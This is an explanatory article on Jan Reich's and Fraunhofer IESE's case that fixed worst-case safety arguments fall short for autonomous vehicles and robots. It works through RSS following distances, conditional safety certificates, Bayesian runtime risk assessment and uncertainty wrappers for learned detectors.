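# Jan Reich's case that static safety arguments fall short for autonomous systems

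## Safety arguments and Jan Reich's work on them

Jan Reich runs the safety engineering department of Fraunhofer IESE, an applied research institute for software engineering in Kaiserslautern, Germany. He works on the assurance of autonomous systems, which means finding ways for makers of driverless cars or mobile robots to justify believing that their machines are safe enough to operate among people. Engineers usually do this with a safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Reich and his colleagues hold that if the argument's assumptions stay fixed once the design is finished, an autonomous system will be either unsafe or too cautious. They want the system to assess risk for itself while it runs.

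### Basic terms

In a made-up example, a robot carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work on foot. A laser scanner at the front measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a controller brakes the robot when a person gets too close. The robot's figures are also made up.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a loaded robot that keeps moving when it ought to stop. The robot hurts nobody in an empty aisle, but the hazard becomes a hazardous event in a situation where someone could be harmed, for instance when a worker is kneeling at a bottom shelf with her back to the robot. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a robot that often bumps people at crawling speed might carry as much risk as one that very rarely crushes somebody, though the public may not accept both equally. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), which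 Reich co-wrote, treats how to weigh such combinations as an open question for society. It also notes that the automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Since some risk always remains, somebody has to decide how much is reasonable.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. For the robot, it might cover level concrete floors, indoor lighting, trained adult staff and speeds up to 2 metres per second. Ramps and visiting school classes would be outside it.

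Conditions also vary inside the ODD, so designers use worst-case assumptions, which are design values set for the most dangerous condition considered possible and applied in every situation. For example, a robot travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 2 metres per second, with half a second to react, it covers 1 metre before braking starts. On a dry floor with a light load, it may then slow at 2 metres per second squared and need 1 more metre, for a total of 2 metres. With a full load on an oily patch, the deceleration may drop to 0.8 metres per second squared, and the total rises to 3.5 metres. A designer who cannot know which floor the robot will meet programs 3.5 metres for all conditions.

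Safety integrity is the degree of confidence that a safety function works when needed. Salem and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by D. Fowler, distinguish it from the amount of risk that the function removes. A braking function that never failed would reduce the risk to some minimum, but real functions fail in two ways, and each adds risk back. The scanner may stop detecting obstacles, so that the robot does not brake at all. Or the controller may brake hard for no reason and throw the pallet onto someone walking alongside, a danger that did not exist before the engineers added the function. The total risk that remains is the residual risk, and it has to stay below the acceptable level.

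### How engineers build the argument at design time

Work starts with a list of hazards, which the engineers draw from accident records, from expert judgement and from asking how the machine could deviate from its intended behaviour. Next they rate each hazard in the situations where it could do damage. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses three ratings: the severity of the possible harm, the exposure (how often the situation arises), and the controllability, meaning how well the driver or other people involved could still avert the harm. Warehouse robots fall under other standards, but the reasoning carries over:

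| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to brake; worker kneels with back turned | High | Several times a shift | Poor |
| Robot fails to brake; worker faces it in a wide aisle | High | Almost constant | Good: the worker steps aside |
| Robot brakes without cause; worker walks beside the load | Moderate | Occasional | Poor |

For cars, the three ratings together yield an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement, and attach the required integrity to it. For the robot, the goal might be that it never strikes a person while moving. Detailed requirements follow from this goal. The scanner must detect a kneeling adult at 3.5 metres, the brakes must engage within half a second, and the robot must stop if the scanner itself fails.

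The engineers then gather evidence, which includes braking trials on an oiled floor, failure rates for the scanner, code reviews and simulations. They also need an argument that connects this evidence to the claim it is meant to support. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, two of Reich's colleagues, describe the structure of such an argument in an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. The top-level claim, for example that the product is safe, rests on premises. Each premise is then treated as a claim with its own premises, until the engineers reach statements that a document or a test result can support directly. In their example, the safety of a product depends on control of the electrical hazard, which depends on an intact power cable, which depends on adequate insulation.

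Many of these steps hold only under assumptions, which the engineers also write into the argument. For example, the claim that the robot stops in time follows from the braking trials only if no floor in the warehouse is more slippery than the one in the trials. Once the argument is complete, an assessor examines it and the maker releases the robot. From then on, the robot works with the values that the argument justified.

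### Why this suits closed systems with an operator

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) do not dispute the procedure's good record. They trace its present trouble to the fact that experts wrote the current standards when most systems were closed and had little automation. In a closed system, one manufacturer knows all the parts and can say fairly exactly what conditions they will meet. The list of hazards can then be nearly complete, and assuming a worst-case value loses little because conditions hardly vary.

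A human operator covers much of what the list leaves out. If the pallets travelled on an ordinary forklift truck, the driver would slow down on a wet floor and stop for a dropped glove that might have a hand in it, even if no engineer had foreseen the glove. The operator also implicitly settles how much risk is acceptable. According to Salem and colleagues, a human driver's abilities served as the reference for accepted risk in driver assistance for cars, as long as the driver could overrule the system or the system stepped in only where no human could have coped.

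ISO 26262 relies on the same experience. It ties each ASIL to a set of measures that practitioners know to be sufficient, but doesn't specify how much risk those measures remove or what level of risk is reasonable. That was tolerable while the experience applied. For vehicles that drive without constant human supervision (SAE Level 3 and above), Salem and colleagues find no agreement on what level of risk is reasonable or which measures would achieve it.

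### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Writers on safety use "dynamic" for both updating the safety argument between software releases and assessing risk during operation, and the two are easy to confuse.

Engineers do the updating. Suppose the maker of the robot replaces the software that recognises people in the scanner data. The old detection tests do not apply to the new software, but the braking trials remain valid. Sorting the affected evidence from the unaffected is called change impact analysis, and engineers do it largely to save money. Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, expect that makers will have to update automated vehicles for as long as the vehicles are in service, because traffic rules will change and new kinds of road user will appear. Because repeating every safety procedure at every update would make the product unaffordable, they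 want engineers to regenerate only the evidence that a change affects.

The machine assesses risk at runtime, with no engineer present. For example, a robot might detect a dry floor and a light load and keep 2 metres from people instead of 3.5. It chooses this distance within limits that the engineers justified beforehand, so nobody has to rewrite the safety argument at that moment.

The distinction matters because solving one problem does not help solve the other. A manufacturer could revise its safety argument every week and still prescribe 3.5 metres in every aisle. Reich works on both problems, but his case against static safety arguments, whose assumptions about the environment and the system do not change during operation, concerns runtime. He and his colleagues propose a runtime remedy called dynamic risk management.

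Monitoring connects the two activities. In the KAN article, Adler and Kläs suggest building parts of the assurance case into the system's software, so that it can check in service whether key assumptions still hold and engineers can correct the case when they do not. Researchers at Reich's institute, Fraunhofer IESE, have the related aim of deriving safety performance indicators from a safety case, according to *GSN with safeTbox*, the institute's description of its software for drawing safety arguments as diagrams. These indicators are quantities that show during operation how safely the system is performing. Monitoring of this kind provides information for the next revision of the case and can leave the robot's behaviour unchanged.

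### Reich's career and the VVM project

Reich received a master's degree in automotive computer science from TU Kaiserslautern in 2017 and joined Fraunhofer IESE as a full-time researcher the same year. He researched "Dynamic Assurances for Connected Autonomous Systems", which in practice meant safety monitors that run inside the system and observe its surroundings and its own condition. According to his profile page, Fraunhofer IESE's *Jan Reich*, he has led the department since 2024, and his main role in design-time work was coordinating the safety argumentation framework in the German research project VVM (Verification and Validation Methods).

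VVM ran from 2019 to 2023 as a successor to PEGASUS, a project on testing automated driving. Bosch and BMW coordinated it, and the German economics ministry provided funding. VVM expanded the scope from testing to the whole development process and added city traffic. Its position paper, which Reich edited with nine others, describes how to reduce an unlimited variety of traffic situations to a large but finite set of scenarios. Each scenario describes a type of situation and gives ranges for its parameters, such as speeds and distances. Engineers use the same set to analyse hazards, specify behaviour and run tests. They test mostly in simulation and confirm the results with trials on proving grounds and public roads.

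The safety argument has to combine the output into an answer to the question "Why is this ADS safe enough?", as Galbas and colleagues phrase it (an ADS is an automated driving system). The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Below it, one line of argument concerns the vehicle's performance, and another the quality of the process that produced it. A third concerns how much confidence to place in the other two. For this, the framework requires engineers to state possible objections to their own argument and rebut them, a step that is easy to neglect. The project published the structure as a template that a manufacturer can fill in for a particular vehicle.

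This is a design-time argument for a vehicle on public roads, and it holds only if the scenarios represent the ODD well enough. VVM's approach is to compare the set of scenarios with real traffic until no unknown scenario turns up. In the position paper, Galbas and colleagues concede that even if the number of safety-critical factors is manageable, testing all their combinations would exceed any realistic budget. They also call for better on-board methods to tell whether a vehicle is still inside its ODD, a check that has to happen at runtime.

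### Certification and software updates, 2025 and 2026

Reich criticizes static arguments but has not given up the design-time safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) reports that international regulation requires a safety argumentation for type approval of automated vehicles. Reich's own technical work also depends on the design-time safety case. Schneider and colleagues present runtime risk management as an additional layer above simpler protective mechanisms, and safety still depends on the simpler mechanisms, which engineers assure in the traditional way.

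His recent public statements are mostly about making the design-time case faster to produce and maintain. In *Digital safety certification*, a conference talk in May 2025, Reich (2025) addressed companies that see the complexity of regulations and standards as a major obstacle. According to the abstract, driving systems are becoming more intelligent, while the people who certify them work with tools that don't use linked data or AI-based automation. Reich proposed digital, continuous certification that connects approval, liability, risk-based safety cases and monitoring after deployment.

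By autumn 2026 the pressure on safety cases came from AI in software development. AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners, is building AI-assisted tools for software-defined vehicles, whose functions depend largely on software and change with updates. In the long term, it aims for AI to support up to 80 per cent of engineering tasks. In the October press release, idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), Reich saw little point in much faster development "if the safety case then lags behind by months". IESE is studying whether AI can extract safety-relevant knowledge from standards and help with change impact analysis, and how engineers can check and correct its output.

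A second project, Mod2SDV, deals with updates directly. In the December release, idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), Reich says that a software update should not force engineers to redo the entire safety verification. The project aims to identify, as automatically as possible, how a change affects safety, which verifications remain valid and what needs checking again. IESE contributes models that link hazard analyses and safety concepts to the vehicle's architecture, so that software can trace the effects of a change through them. Mod2SDV has only just begun. The tracing is the delicate part, because a missed dependency leaves an outdated test result in the safety argument that looks as sound as the rest.

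## Why fixed worst-case assumptions are said to fail

The case against static safety arguments is spread across papers, theses and press releases from 2018 onwards, and Reich co-wrote only some of them. The December 2026 release on idw calls him "Dr. Jan Reich", but his profile at Fraunhofer IESE does not mention a doctoral thesis, and other people wrote the book-length treatments from Kaiserslautern.

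### The argument in five premises

1. Risk depends on the situation. Schneider and colleagues build on this point: both the likelihood that a hazard turns into an accident and the severity of that accident vary with the circumstances in which the system is operating.
2. In an open context, such as a public road, nobody can list all the relevant situations in advance. The plainest statement comes from Feth (2020), in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*: a system in an open environment will meet "unthought-of situations", so engineers cannot analyse all of its behaviour during development.
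3. A component that learns from data has no complete specification, and its error rate varies with conditions. As Schneider and colleagues explain, engineers train neural networks to detect people in camera images because it is so hard to specify by hand how to do it. For the same reason they have no full list of requirements to check the network against. Fog or other noise in the image makes a wrong answer more likely.
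4. Engineers who write a static safety argument must still settle on one assumption for all situations. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, expected established static methods to lead to very strict worst-case assumptions.
5. A mild assumption is unsafe in some situations, and a severe one is needlessly restrictive in most. Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, make the complaint about restriction: autonomous vehicles cannot reach their full performance because design-time methods assume the worst about the surroundings.

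If all this holds, the system has to find out during operation which situation it is in and choose its margins to match.

Few dispute that risk depends on the situation, and ISO 26262 already has engineers rate each hazard in different situations. But the most demanding rating then sets the requirement, which the vehicle must meet in every situation.

An open context and machine learning create separate difficulties, though people often blame machine learning for both. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a review of the literature on automated driving, compares the difficulties of an open context with the "(alleged)" difficulties of AI-based systems. It attributes the uncertainty of an open context to unpredictability, incomplete knowledge of the world and complexity, none of which requires a neural network. A car with hand-written software could still encounter a hazard that no engineer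 had thought of, such as a mattress on the motorway.

### The dilemma in a following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule gives the gap that a car must leave so that it cannot hit the car ahead, however suddenly the other driver brakes, as long as both cars stay within assumed limits. During its response time *ρ*, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder until it stops. The car ahead brakes at *B* at most. When both travel at speed *v*, the minimum gap is

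*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead needs.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 6 or more. It travels at most 47 metres before stopping: 10 at its original speed, 0.25 more from the acceleration, and 36.75 while braking. If the car ahead can brake at 9 metres per second squared, it stops within 22.2 metres, so the gap must be 24.8 metres. If the vehicle ahead is a heavily loaded van that can brake at 6 at most, it needs 33.3 metres to stop, so a gap of 13.7 metres is enough.

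Engineers who have to choose one gap for all traffic get one of these results:

| Gap chosen | Car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² | Car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7 m | Collision, with a closing speed of about 10 m/s | No collision |
| 24.8 m | No collision | No collision, and 11.1 m of unneeded space |

The unneeded space reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, about 3,900 cars an hour could pass a given point with the shorter gap and about 2,400 with the longer one.

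Fixed worst-case assumptions may also reduce safety. Schneider and colleagues observe that human drivers break the RSS rules quite often, so a car that obeys them with fixed parameters may drive too cautiously, which does not necessarily make it safer and may make it less safe. They do not explain how, but a driver could, for example, pull into the 24.8-metre gap, making the automated car brake to restore it and forcing the driver behind to react. They suggest adjusting the RSS parameters at runtime.

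Learned components raise the same difficulty. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, and 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog. On average it misses about 1 in 1,700. Engineers who use the average in their safety argument understate the miss rate in fog by a factor of 17. If they use the fog figure, the car has to drive in clear weather as though the detector missed 100 times as many people as it does.

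### How the idea developed, and who says "unsafe"

Mario Trapp, now director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, made an early version of this argument with Weiß and Schneider in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018). They argued that automation, cooperation between systems and AI all create uncertainty that makes established safety methods hard to apply. They proposed that a system should monitor its own safety and adapt, and worked this through for a single car. A year later, Weiss and Trapp added that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

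Feth's thesis, from the same year, starts from the limits of conventional risk assessment, which depends on extensive work during development and cannot cover behaviour in situations nobody has imagined. The thesis therefore presents a way to assess the risk of a system's behaviour dynamically. In 2020, Reich and Trapp presented a runtime risk monitor meant to be most useful when conditions are better than the worst case. Haupt (2025), in *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, applied runtime risk assessment to a motorway assistance function in simulation.

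Most of this work is about lost performance. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonome Systeme erfordern Paradigmenwechsel im Safety Engineering* (2021), a release announcing the joint project LOPAAS, described the main challenge as ensuring safety without limiting speed so tightly that the vehicle loses its benefit. According to the release, car makers' pilot studies confirmed passengers' impression that autonomous vehicles are mostly slow and hesitant. Schneider and colleagues also describe better performance as the main goal of dynamic risk management.

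The claim that a static argument leaves a system unsafe is harder to find in Reich's publications. Reich and colleagues (2020) come closest in a paper on vehicle platooning, where they say that engineers can hardly assure such cooperating systems without work at both design time and runtime. But their claim is about whether engineers can demonstrate safety, and a vehicle may be safe without such proof.

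Other groups criticise static approaches more directly. *ReSonAte* (2021), which presents another method of runtime risk assessment, calls design-time hazard analysis inadequate in highly dynamic situations. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) warns that assumptions may stop holding during operation, so static assurance quickly becomes obsolete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data, describes traditional assurance as highly conservative. It also warns that autonomous systems lack well-understood guarantees, which can lead to hazardous failures.

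These statements appear as motivation at the start of technical papers, and none includes data on how often a static argument has led to an accident, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A conscientious engineer would never knowingly choose the 13.7-metre gap, but the value she takes for the worst case may turn out not to be the worst. Suppose she has chosen 24.8 metres, and the rear car is on wet leaves and can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, while the car ahead is on clean asphalt and still brakes at 9. The rear car then needs a gap of 43.2 metres, over 18 metres more than it has. A car that assessed risk at runtime would avoid the collision only if it recognised the leaves, and whether anyone can trust it to do so is a separate question.

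The two complaints have different causes. A system is unsafe because the engineers missed something, but it would be too cautious even if they had foreseen every condition, because conditions vary.

### Narrowing the operational design domain

A manufacturer could avoid the dilemma by shrinking the ODD until one assumption fits all of it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives London's Docklands Light Railway as an example of an autonomous system in a controlled environment. Physical barriers restrict people's access to the tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. The paper reports that such systems have good safety records.

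This works where somebody controls the surroundings, as in a railway, a mine or a fenced-off factory hall. It works less well among members of the public, whose behaviour is hard to predict even in a small area. IESE and the robotics laboratory (RRLab) of the university in Kaiserslautern have studied an autonomous shuttle bus for pedestrian zones, a far narrower ODD than city traffic. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* still attributes poor availability largely to overly conservative assumptions about how nearby people and machines will behave.

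A vehicle can also leave its ODD without changing location, for instance when a rainstorm starts. McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems will always stay inside their ODD. They want engineers to plan for safe operation outside it, because handing control back to a person may be infeasible or unethical. Narrowing the ODD reduces the number of situations engineers have to foresee, but the vehicle will reach its limits more often and so depend more on detecting them at runtime.

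### Several foreseen cases instead of one

Engineers could also include more than one case in the argument. For example, they could justify a distance of 24.8 metres behind ordinary cars and 13.7 metres behind heavily loaded vans, and complete the evidence for both before release. This refutes the premise, if taken literally, that a design-time argument needs one assumption for all situations.

Fraunhofer IESE has itself used this approach for more than ten years. Its conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, state which guarantees a system gives under which conditions, and experts check all of them at design time. Schneider and colleagues say the method structures an unknown context into "a series of foreseen variants". They say it improves significantly on a completely static approach, and they see room for more powerful probabilistic methods.

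The disagreement is then about how much a list of cases can cover. Ten conditions with three grades each give 59,049 combinations, and for anything missing from the list the vehicle has to assume the worst case or stop. The vehicle also has to decide which case applies. If it mistakes an empty van with good brakes for a loaded one, it will follow at 13.7 metres when it needs more, however carefully the engineers justified both distances. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns performance estimates for learned components, notes that it may be uncertain even whether a category such as rain or night applies, and that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint holds, not how likely a failure is.

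The premise still holds in a weaker form, in which engineers must fix one assumption for each case they foresaw. That is a real improvement on a single assumption for everything, and it may be enough for a robot that works on dry and wet floors. On a public road, it still doesn't cover the unforeseen cases. It also relies on a runtime judgement about which case applies, so the argument is no longer fully static.

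### Supplementing existing processes

McDermid and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but draw a different conclusion. They think that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them. They think engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, and they worry about whether the scenarios suffice. They also note that when a component is trained on data, its objectives are not directly defined.

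The York group's remedy is more thorough work on the safety case. Its SACE process covers the whole system in eight phases, which include defining the operating context, finding hazardous scenarios, managing failures and planning for operation outside the intended domain. The resulting safety case is used to decide whether to deploy the system. A companion process, AMLAS, covers learned components. Engineers derive performance and robustness requirements for the component, check the training data, test the model on unseen data, and confirm that the results hold on the actual hardware. People outside the York group have used AMLAS for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. Engineers can therefore build a safety case for a learned component with a limited task even without a complete specification.

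The Fraunhofer researchers do not dispute most of this. Their runtime layer sits on top of conventionally assured mechanisms, and McDermid and colleagues want autonomous systems to monitor their own health and change their mode of operation when a sensor fails. The two groups have also worked on the same remedy. York was a partner in LOPAAS, and Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) credits researchers from IESE, IKS and York jointly with a dynamic risk management system.

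The York processes leave the problem of excessive caution largely open. McDermid and colleagues list availability among the issues that still need attention, and a vehicle could complete all eight phases with an excellent safety case and still creep along an empty street. They also acknowledge that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. Someone who mainly fears an unsafe system has good reason to start with their method, but an operator whose shuttle keeps stopping for no reason needs something more.

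Trapp has described the break with the past in stronger terms. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a seminar report he co-edited, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call it widely accepted that AI is "disruptive for safety engineering methods and practices". He restated the case in a 2026 lecture at McMaster University. The lecture announcement says that traditional approaches based on complete specification and upfront guarantees no longer suffice, because AI systems depend on data, are hard to predict and fail in new ways. It does not mention the drawbacks of strict worst-case assumptions, which Weiss and Trapp complained about in 2019. It still concludes that engineers must extend the traditional approaches, as McDermid and colleagues also recommend.

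## How a system assesses risk while it runs

Dynamic risk management (DRM) is Fraunhofer IESE's scheme for choosing safety margins during operation. Schneider and colleagues liken it to the way people operate dangerous machines. A driver on a wet evening, for example, watches the road, thinks about what the cyclist ahead might do, remembers that the tyres are worn, and slows down. DRM repeats a similar sequence continuously, in a loop that its designers took from research on self-adapting software:

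| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sensor data, self-diagnosis, messages from other systems | A description of the surroundings and of the system's own condition |
| Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) | The surroundings, and the behaviour the system intends | A risk rating for that behaviour |
| Dynamic capability assessment (DCA) | The system's condition, and guarantees from partner systems | The safety guarantees that hold at the moment |
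| Dynamic risk control | Risk ratings and guarantees | A plan that is safe and loses as little performance as possible |
| Execute | The plan | New settings, such as a speed limit or a following distance |

The vehicle's ordinary driving function runs alongside this loop and uses the same perception data, and DRM adjusts its safety parameters.

The plan needs both assessments because the same fault can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A warehouse robot whose scanner has lost half its range could continue slowly down a locked, empty aisle, but it should stop where people are walking. A design based on the worst case would make the robot stop in both places.

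Schneider and colleagues call DRM a vision and a framework, and engineers can use different methods for its steps. Fraunhofer IESE's own methods are ConSerts for capabilities and SINADRA for risk. The institute combined the two in a project on Hitachi's warehouse robots.

### Which guarantees hold at the moment

A single machine can assess much of its capability from its own diagnostics. Assessment is harder when machines from different manufacturers work together, because two machines that are safe separately may not be safe together. Schneider and colleagues explain conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) using a tractor and a round baler, which gathers cut hay and rolls it into bales. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. The baler's manufacturer knows from industry guidelines which commands a tractor accepts, but not how reliably a particular tractor carries them out.

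In the example, the manufacturers have agreed that the baling application is responsible for the combination of tractor and baler while it is running. Its engineers therefore look for hazards of the combination, such as the tractor accelerating when it should not. They handle causes inside the baler by conventional means. For causes in the tractor, or in a sensor from a third company, they set demands, which are conditions that the tractor or sensor has to guarantee.

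Each machine carries a ConSert that links its possible guarantees to such demands and to facts it can check itself. The evaluation starts with the machines that depend on no others, such as a scanner that locates the rows of hay. These machines pass their guarantees up to the machines that rely on them, until the baling application determines what it can guarantee for the whole combination. It might then allow 15 km/h with a tractor that guarantees precise steering and 8 km/h with a less precise one (both speeds are invented).

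*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works out when two trucks can safely drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the follower. The follower can guarantee safety at a small distance if the radio delay stays below 300 milliseconds, the follower can determine its own speed, and the leader's reported speed is wrong by at most 2 km/h. The leader can guarantee that accuracy only while two different speed measurements work, one from the wheel sensors of its stability control and one from the engine speed.

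If the stability control fails, the leader can guarantee its speed only to within 4 km/h. This guarantee is too weak for the small distance, so the follower switches to a lower level of performance. The trucks save less fuel but don't have to break up the platoon.

Schneider and colleagues expect DCA to reach high safety integrity without much difficulty, because ConSerts use simple Boolean logic (combinations of "and" and "or") and engineers can develop them with common safety methods. Engineers still use worst-case assumptions, but only for the current situation. The measurements that describe this situation must be as trustworthy as the hazard requires. For the distance between the trucks, Reich and colleagues require ASIL D, the most demanding automotive level.

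### What other road users are about to do

Yes-or-no conditions work well for sensors but less well for people, whose next move can only be predicted with some probability. Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) has to select the features of a situation that affect risk, project them into the future and rate the result.

A common measure of risk is the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second with 13.7 metres between them, the gap is not closing and the measure shows no danger. If the car ahead then brakes at 9 metres per second squared, half a second later the time to collision is 2.8 seconds, but by then the braking is well under way. The RSS rules allow for sudden braking, but they do so equally on an empty road and beside a school gate. Schneider and colleagues object that both methods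 ignore how road users react to one another. For example, before any brake lights come on, a human driver who sees a child at the kerb already expects the car ahead to brake.

Engineers could also take the risk model from their design-time work. Trapp (2025) illustrates runtime risk models in slides that use ISO 26262 ratings for unintended acceleration on a dry, straight country road. A vehicle with such a model could look up the rating for its current situation, but only if engineers had entered that situation.

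SINADRA builds on Feth's thesis. Feth wanted risk metrics that would work in any situation, so they left out road layout, weather, traffic rules and the interactions between road users. Reich and Trapp put these factors back in, with the aim of imitating how people reason about risk from uncertain knowledge. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source software with four steps. On a town street they might go like this:

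1. The software detects the class of situation, for example following another car past a pedestrian crossing.
2. A Bayesian network predicts intentions, such as a 17 per cent probability that the car ahead will brake hard.
3. The software generates a range of trajectories that the car ahead could follow, some more likely than others.
4. It compares them with its own intended path and rates the risk.

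A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. Engineers can fill in the tables from expert judgement or from data, as Marc Wellstein did for lane changes in a master's thesis at Kaiserslautern. An assessor can question each number because it has a stated meaning, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

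The engineers also decide which variables the network contains, and this limits which unforeseen situations it can handle. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety for Autonomous Systems* presents DRM as a way to cope with situations that nobody considered during development. A network can handle a new combination of familiar factors, such as fog, a pedestrian and a parked van, even if no engineer thought of the three together. But if it has no variable for a mattress on the motorway, the risk estimate will be the same as for an empty lane.

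### A small Bayesian example

All the numbers in this example are invented. One car follows another through a town. A pedestrian is at the kerb in 10 per cent of cases. The car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.20 when a pedestrian is there and 0.01 otherwise. The following car has a camera-based detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the cases where nobody is there.

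Suppose the detector signals a pedestrian. In 1,000 such encounters there are 100 pedestrians, of whom the detector finds 95. It also raises 18 false alarms among the other 900 cases. A pedestrian is therefore really present in 95 of 113 detections, or 84 per cent. The probability of hard braking is

0.84 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.01 ≈ 0.17

If the detector signals nothing, there are 5 missed pedestrians among 887 cases, and the probability of hard braking falls to 0.011.

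Then fog comes down and the detector misses half of all pedestrians, while its false alarms stay at 2 per cent. Now 50 pedestrians are hidden among 932 cases without a detection:

| Conditions | Detector output | Probability of a pedestrian | Probability of hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Pedestrian | 84% | 0.17 |
| Clear | Nothing | 0.6% | 0.011 |
| Fog | Nothing | 5.4% | 0.020 |

The detector output is the same in the last two rows, but the probability of hard braking is nearly twice as high in fog. The car can allow for this only if it has an estimate of how fog affects the detector.

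### How likely the detector is to be wrong

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE developed uncertainty wrappers to provide such estimates. A wrapper is separate software around a learned component and needs no access to the component's inner workings. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) defines uncertainty as the likelihood that the component's output is incorrect. The wrapper gives an upper bound on this likelihood, at a confidence level the engineers choose.

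*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three sources of error. The model may have learned its task imperfectly, the input may be poor because of rain or a dirty lens, or someone may be using the model where it was not meant to work. A GPS position can reveal the last problem, for example by showing that a sign detector trained only for German roads is outside Germany.

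To account for poor input, engineers run the component on images whose correct answers they know. A decision tree sorts the images by conditions such as rain and darkness into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then count the errors in each group on new images and calculate a bound for each group. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and outputs its bound.

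The bound depends heavily on the amount of data. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per group and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Even if the component classified all 200 correctly, the bound would be about 3.4 per cent, because a component with that error rate would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of classifying 200 images without a mistake.

The test used images of German traffic signs with artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects added. The recogniser was wrong on 7.9 per cent of single images. When it took a majority vote over the images of a sign so far, the error rate fell to 5.6 per cent on average, and to 3.7 per cent by the tenth image. The improved wrapper also considered how much the earlier answers agreed. In about two thirds of cases, it could give an upper bound of 0.7 per cent on the chance of error.

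Errors in successive images are not independent, because fog that spoils one image usually spoils the next one too. Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the images' uncertainties, so that two images with a 5 per cent chance of error give 0.25 per cent, makes the estimates far too confident.

In the pedestrian example, a wrapper would estimate the chance that the output "nothing" is wrong, which is 0.6 per cent in clear weather and 5.4 per cent in fog. This differs from the detector's miss rate, which was 5 per cent in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. Engineers who confused the two would get the risk badly wrong. The wrapper's estimate also depends on how common pedestrians were in the calibration images, so it may be too low beside a school, where pedestrians are more common.

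The DRM loop can also count the same condition twice when it uses these estimates. Fog can lower the sensor's assessed capability in DCA and raise the estimated risk in DRA, so the car could slow down twice for the same fog. Schneider and colleagues therefore ask engineers to divide the two assessments carefully.

### Adjusting the following distance

At 20 metres per second, RSS required a distance of 24.8 metres behind a car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared, and 13.7 metres behind one that can brake at 6 metres per second squared at most. DRM could switch between these distances by changing the braking that RSS assumes for the car ahead. Suppose "hard braking" in the Bayesian example means anything above 6 metres per second squared, and the engineers allow the shorter distance as long as the probability of hard braking is below 0.015. In clear weather, when the detector signals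 nothing, the probability is 0.011, so the car follows at 13.7 metres. It falls back to 24.8 metres if the detector signals a pedestrian (0.17), or in fog when the detector signals nothing (0.020).

If the following car slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.3 seconds to satisfy the stricter rule. The car ahead travels about 25 metres in that time, so the pedestrian has to be visible well before it reaches her.

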